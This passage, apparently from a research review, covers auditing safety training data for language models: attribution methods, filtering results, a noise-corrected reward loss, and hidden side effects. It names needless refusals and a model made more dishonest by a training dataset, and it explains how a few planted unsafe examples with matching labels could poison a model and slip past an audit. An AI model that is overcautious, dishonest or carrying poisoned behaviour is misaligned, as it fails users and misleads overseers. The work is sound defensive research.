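| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
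| LESS (a gradient method designed for language models) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient product | 0.371 | 0.234 |

Comparing activations worked almost perfectly on data without refusals. When refusals were added, it and the other influence methods ranked many of them near the top, evidently because the rankings depended more on the subject and style of the examples than on whether the assistant complied. On one dataset, several gradient methods had scored 0.999 or 1.000 with models of about a billion parameters, and adding refusals reduced those scores to between 0.37 and 0.60. An auditor who deleted the top-ranked examples could remove the data that teaches a model to refuse.

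An in-context audit could make the same mistake, because a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request share most of their words. The auditor can test for this by including both kinds of response in a small set of expert-checked examples.

The reference examples also have to be good. When Jiao, Pan and colleagues replaced the reference replies with unsafe replies that the model wrote, most scores for a 1-billion-parameter model fell to about the level of random ranking. The score for LESS dropped from 0.724 to 0.006 on one collection.

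LESS took 9 GPU hours to score about 10,000 examples with Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, scoring the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF would take about 145 GPU hours. Two methods that approximate the full influence formula needed too much compute to run on this model.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues also removed the 30 most suspicious examples from the easier mixture and retrained the models. Using LESS to choose the examples led to the fewest seriously harmful replies in all nine combinations of model and dataset, even though Wildguard had ranked the unsafe examples better on average. The differences may be partly noise, because on one dataset removing a third of the bad data appeared to work better than removing all of it. Llama 3.1 8B gave seriously harmful replies 22.7% of the time after LESS had removed 30 examples, but 32.0% of the time when it had trained on no unsafe examples.

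Other work also favours activations over gradients of the model's parameters. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* describes parameter gradients as noisy and computationally demanding, and traces harmful outputs using activations and their gradients instead. *Concept Influence* reports that its method performed best of four attribution methods on four datasets that make a model behave badly, though approximations that need less computation often matched ordinary influence functions. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the language model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests during preference training. A probe of the model's activations identified the examples responsible, and removing them and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

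### What removing the flagged examples achieves

Filtering works much better when the unwanted behaviour comes from a few identifiable examples. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee first tested filtering on a dataset where they knew which examples caused the behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture made a model give harmful replies to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then used each filtering method to choose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

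| Method of choosing | Risky examples removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence scores | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Finding bad examples is easy when they make up half the data and the auditor knows how many to remove. Risky financial advice may also be unusually easy to recognise, since Tyagi and colleagues separated it perfectly from safer advice using only likelihood. The influence scores still did poorly, although they required the most computation.

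Rosser and Lee then tried to remove seven behaviours from a model trained on a more typical mixture of 25,000 examples. They deleted the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible for each behaviour. For most behaviours, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the 10% that seemed most responsible didn't stop the model from using them. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned this style in earlier training and that almost any assistant data would bring it out.

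Refusal was the exception. Training only on coding problems didn't make the model refuse more often, but adding back the examples that a probe or judge had linked to refusal did. This is encouraging for audits of refusal data because it suggests the model learned the behaviour from identifiable examples. The experiment used a 1% sample of the original dataset and trained only a small set of added parameters, so full training might give different results.

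### Learning from noisy preferences without deleting them

A developer can also keep the suspicious examples and correct for their expected errors during training. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for reward models. They use a small set of trusted labels to estimate two error rates for every example:

- μ, the chance that annotators would record a good reply as bad
- ν, the chance that they would record a bad reply as good

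The corrected loss for a reply recorded as good is

[(1 − ν) × loss if good − μ × loss if bad] / (1 − μ − ν)

For a reply recorded as bad, the formula swaps the two losses and the two error rates. If the estimated rates are right, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss under the true label.

Suppose μ is 0.1, ν is 0.2, and the reward model gives a good reply a 0.9 probability of being good. With the true label, its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The corrected loss is −0.209 if annotators record the reply as good and 2.930 if they record it as bad. They record it correctly nine times in ten, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.209) + 0.1 × 2.930 = 0.105, the same as the loss with the true label.

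The researchers treated the existing labels of PKU-SafeRLHF and two other datasets as correct, kept 5% of them clean and corrupted the rest, making errors more likely on some examples than others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ordinary training explained 65.2% of the variation in the clean test labels, and CleanRM explained 80.3%. A version of CleanRM that assumed the same error rate for every example explained 68.9%, so estimating a separate rate for each example accounted for much of the gain.

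Assistants trained with CleanRM also scored higher on safety. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 when trained with CleanRM and 0.665 when trained with the ordinary reward model. Its safety score was also higher with CleanRM on two other tests, and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

These results come from simulated errors, and real annotators may make mistakes that are harder to predict. The method also needs trusted labels, and if a developer reads labels that mark "safer" responses as marking "safe" ones, the corrections will include the same mistake. Checking 5% of a dataset as large as HH-RLHF would mean reading about 8,000 pairs, or 134 hours at a minute each, but the developer could also use those labels to measure the audit's precision and recall.

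### Which model should do the scoring?

A model trained on similar safety labels is a risky auditor because it may have learned the same mistakes. Pan, Shi and colleagues report that Wildguard does better on data like its own training data. In the *DATE-LM* tests, it scored 0.930 on the XSTest-response dataset, which came from the same paper as Wildguard, but 0.560 on ToxicChat. Familiarity can't fully explain this gap, because Llama Guard 3, from a different developer, had a similar one, scoring 0.916 and 0.445.

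When an ordinary assistant is used to compute the likelihood of written replies, its safety training also skews the results. The training makes refusals likely and detailed answers to sensitive questions unlikely, whether or not the answers are harmful. So the audit may miss a needless refusal to explain how to kill a child process on a computer, and flag a correct, useful answer to the same question.

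A base model hasn't had this training, but it may assign the highest likelihood to a harmful reply when the request is harmful. Kumar and colleagues used models whose safety training had been removed, which probably have the same tendency. They compared each model's own reply with the recorded safe and unsafe replies, and classed a pair as difficult if the model's reply was closer to the unsafe one. They kept the difficult pairs and trained on them last. An auditor who treated the same signal as evidence of a wrong label could discard the examples most useful for training the model.

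A base model is better suited to predicting labels than to scoring the replies, because the demonstrations can show it the safety policy. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model without human labels, and its safety results suggest that a base model already represents harm well enough to be useful. Those results are evidence that it can produce labels, but it could still be poor at finding mistakes in existing ones.

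Song and colleagues' repair of HH-RLHF comes closest to a direct test of in-context scoring on safety data. Its half-point gain in accuracy is weak evidence of an improvement and doesn't show that the model became safer. Tyagi and colleagues' likelihood scores, which used no demonstrations, were much better at finding unsafe medical advice than insecure code. An auditor shouldn't assume that a model good at detecting one kind of harm will detect another.

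The safest approach is to run a pilot that compares a base model with an assistant model on an expert-labelled sample. The sample should include refusals, harmless questions that sound dangerous, sensitive questions with good answers, and language whose harm depends on the speaker, such as reclaimed slurs.

### Harm that no single example shows

Even a small number of unsafe examples can change a model's behaviour. In one *DATE-LM* experiment, adding 66 unsafe examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of seriously harmful replies from 62% to 86%. When unsafe examples are this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber the unsafe examples an audit correctly flags.

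If someone planted those 66 examples deliberately, their labels might also agree with one another, and the audit could miss them whether it used random or similar demonstrations. A prompt with 100 random demonstrations would contain, on average, fewer than one of the other 65, so the model would be unlikely to detect the pattern. A prompt built from similar examples might contain many of them, but their matching labels would then raise one another's scores.

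*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* reports that fine-tuning datasets often contain samples that weaken a model's safety training without looking obviously harmful. The method searches for them in the activations of the layers most involved in safety. A likelihood score would be unlikely to flag a correct, fluent answer to an innocent question, and if it did, an expert reviewer would probably dismiss the flag.

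Training can even pass on a trait through text about something else. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier experiments in which models picked up preferences or harmful tendencies from unrelated material, including sequences of numbers. It also cites an accidental case, in which a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest.

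Ye and colleagues collected thousands of datasets with hidden side effects and tested whether people could predict them. Machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 datasets and chose between possible effects. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones.

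A leave-one-out score is poorly suited to detecting a trait that the whole dataset carries, because every example may fit well with the rest. Influence methods that start from a known harmful reply don't help if nobody has noticed the side effect yet. The auditor can ask a capable model to predict the effects of the dataset as a whole. A more direct test is to fine-tune a small model on the data and see how it behaves on unrelated questions. Many of the side effects that Ye and colleagues found in a 1.7-billion-parameter model also appeared in larger models and in other model families, so a small-scale test could give a useful warning before the full training run.
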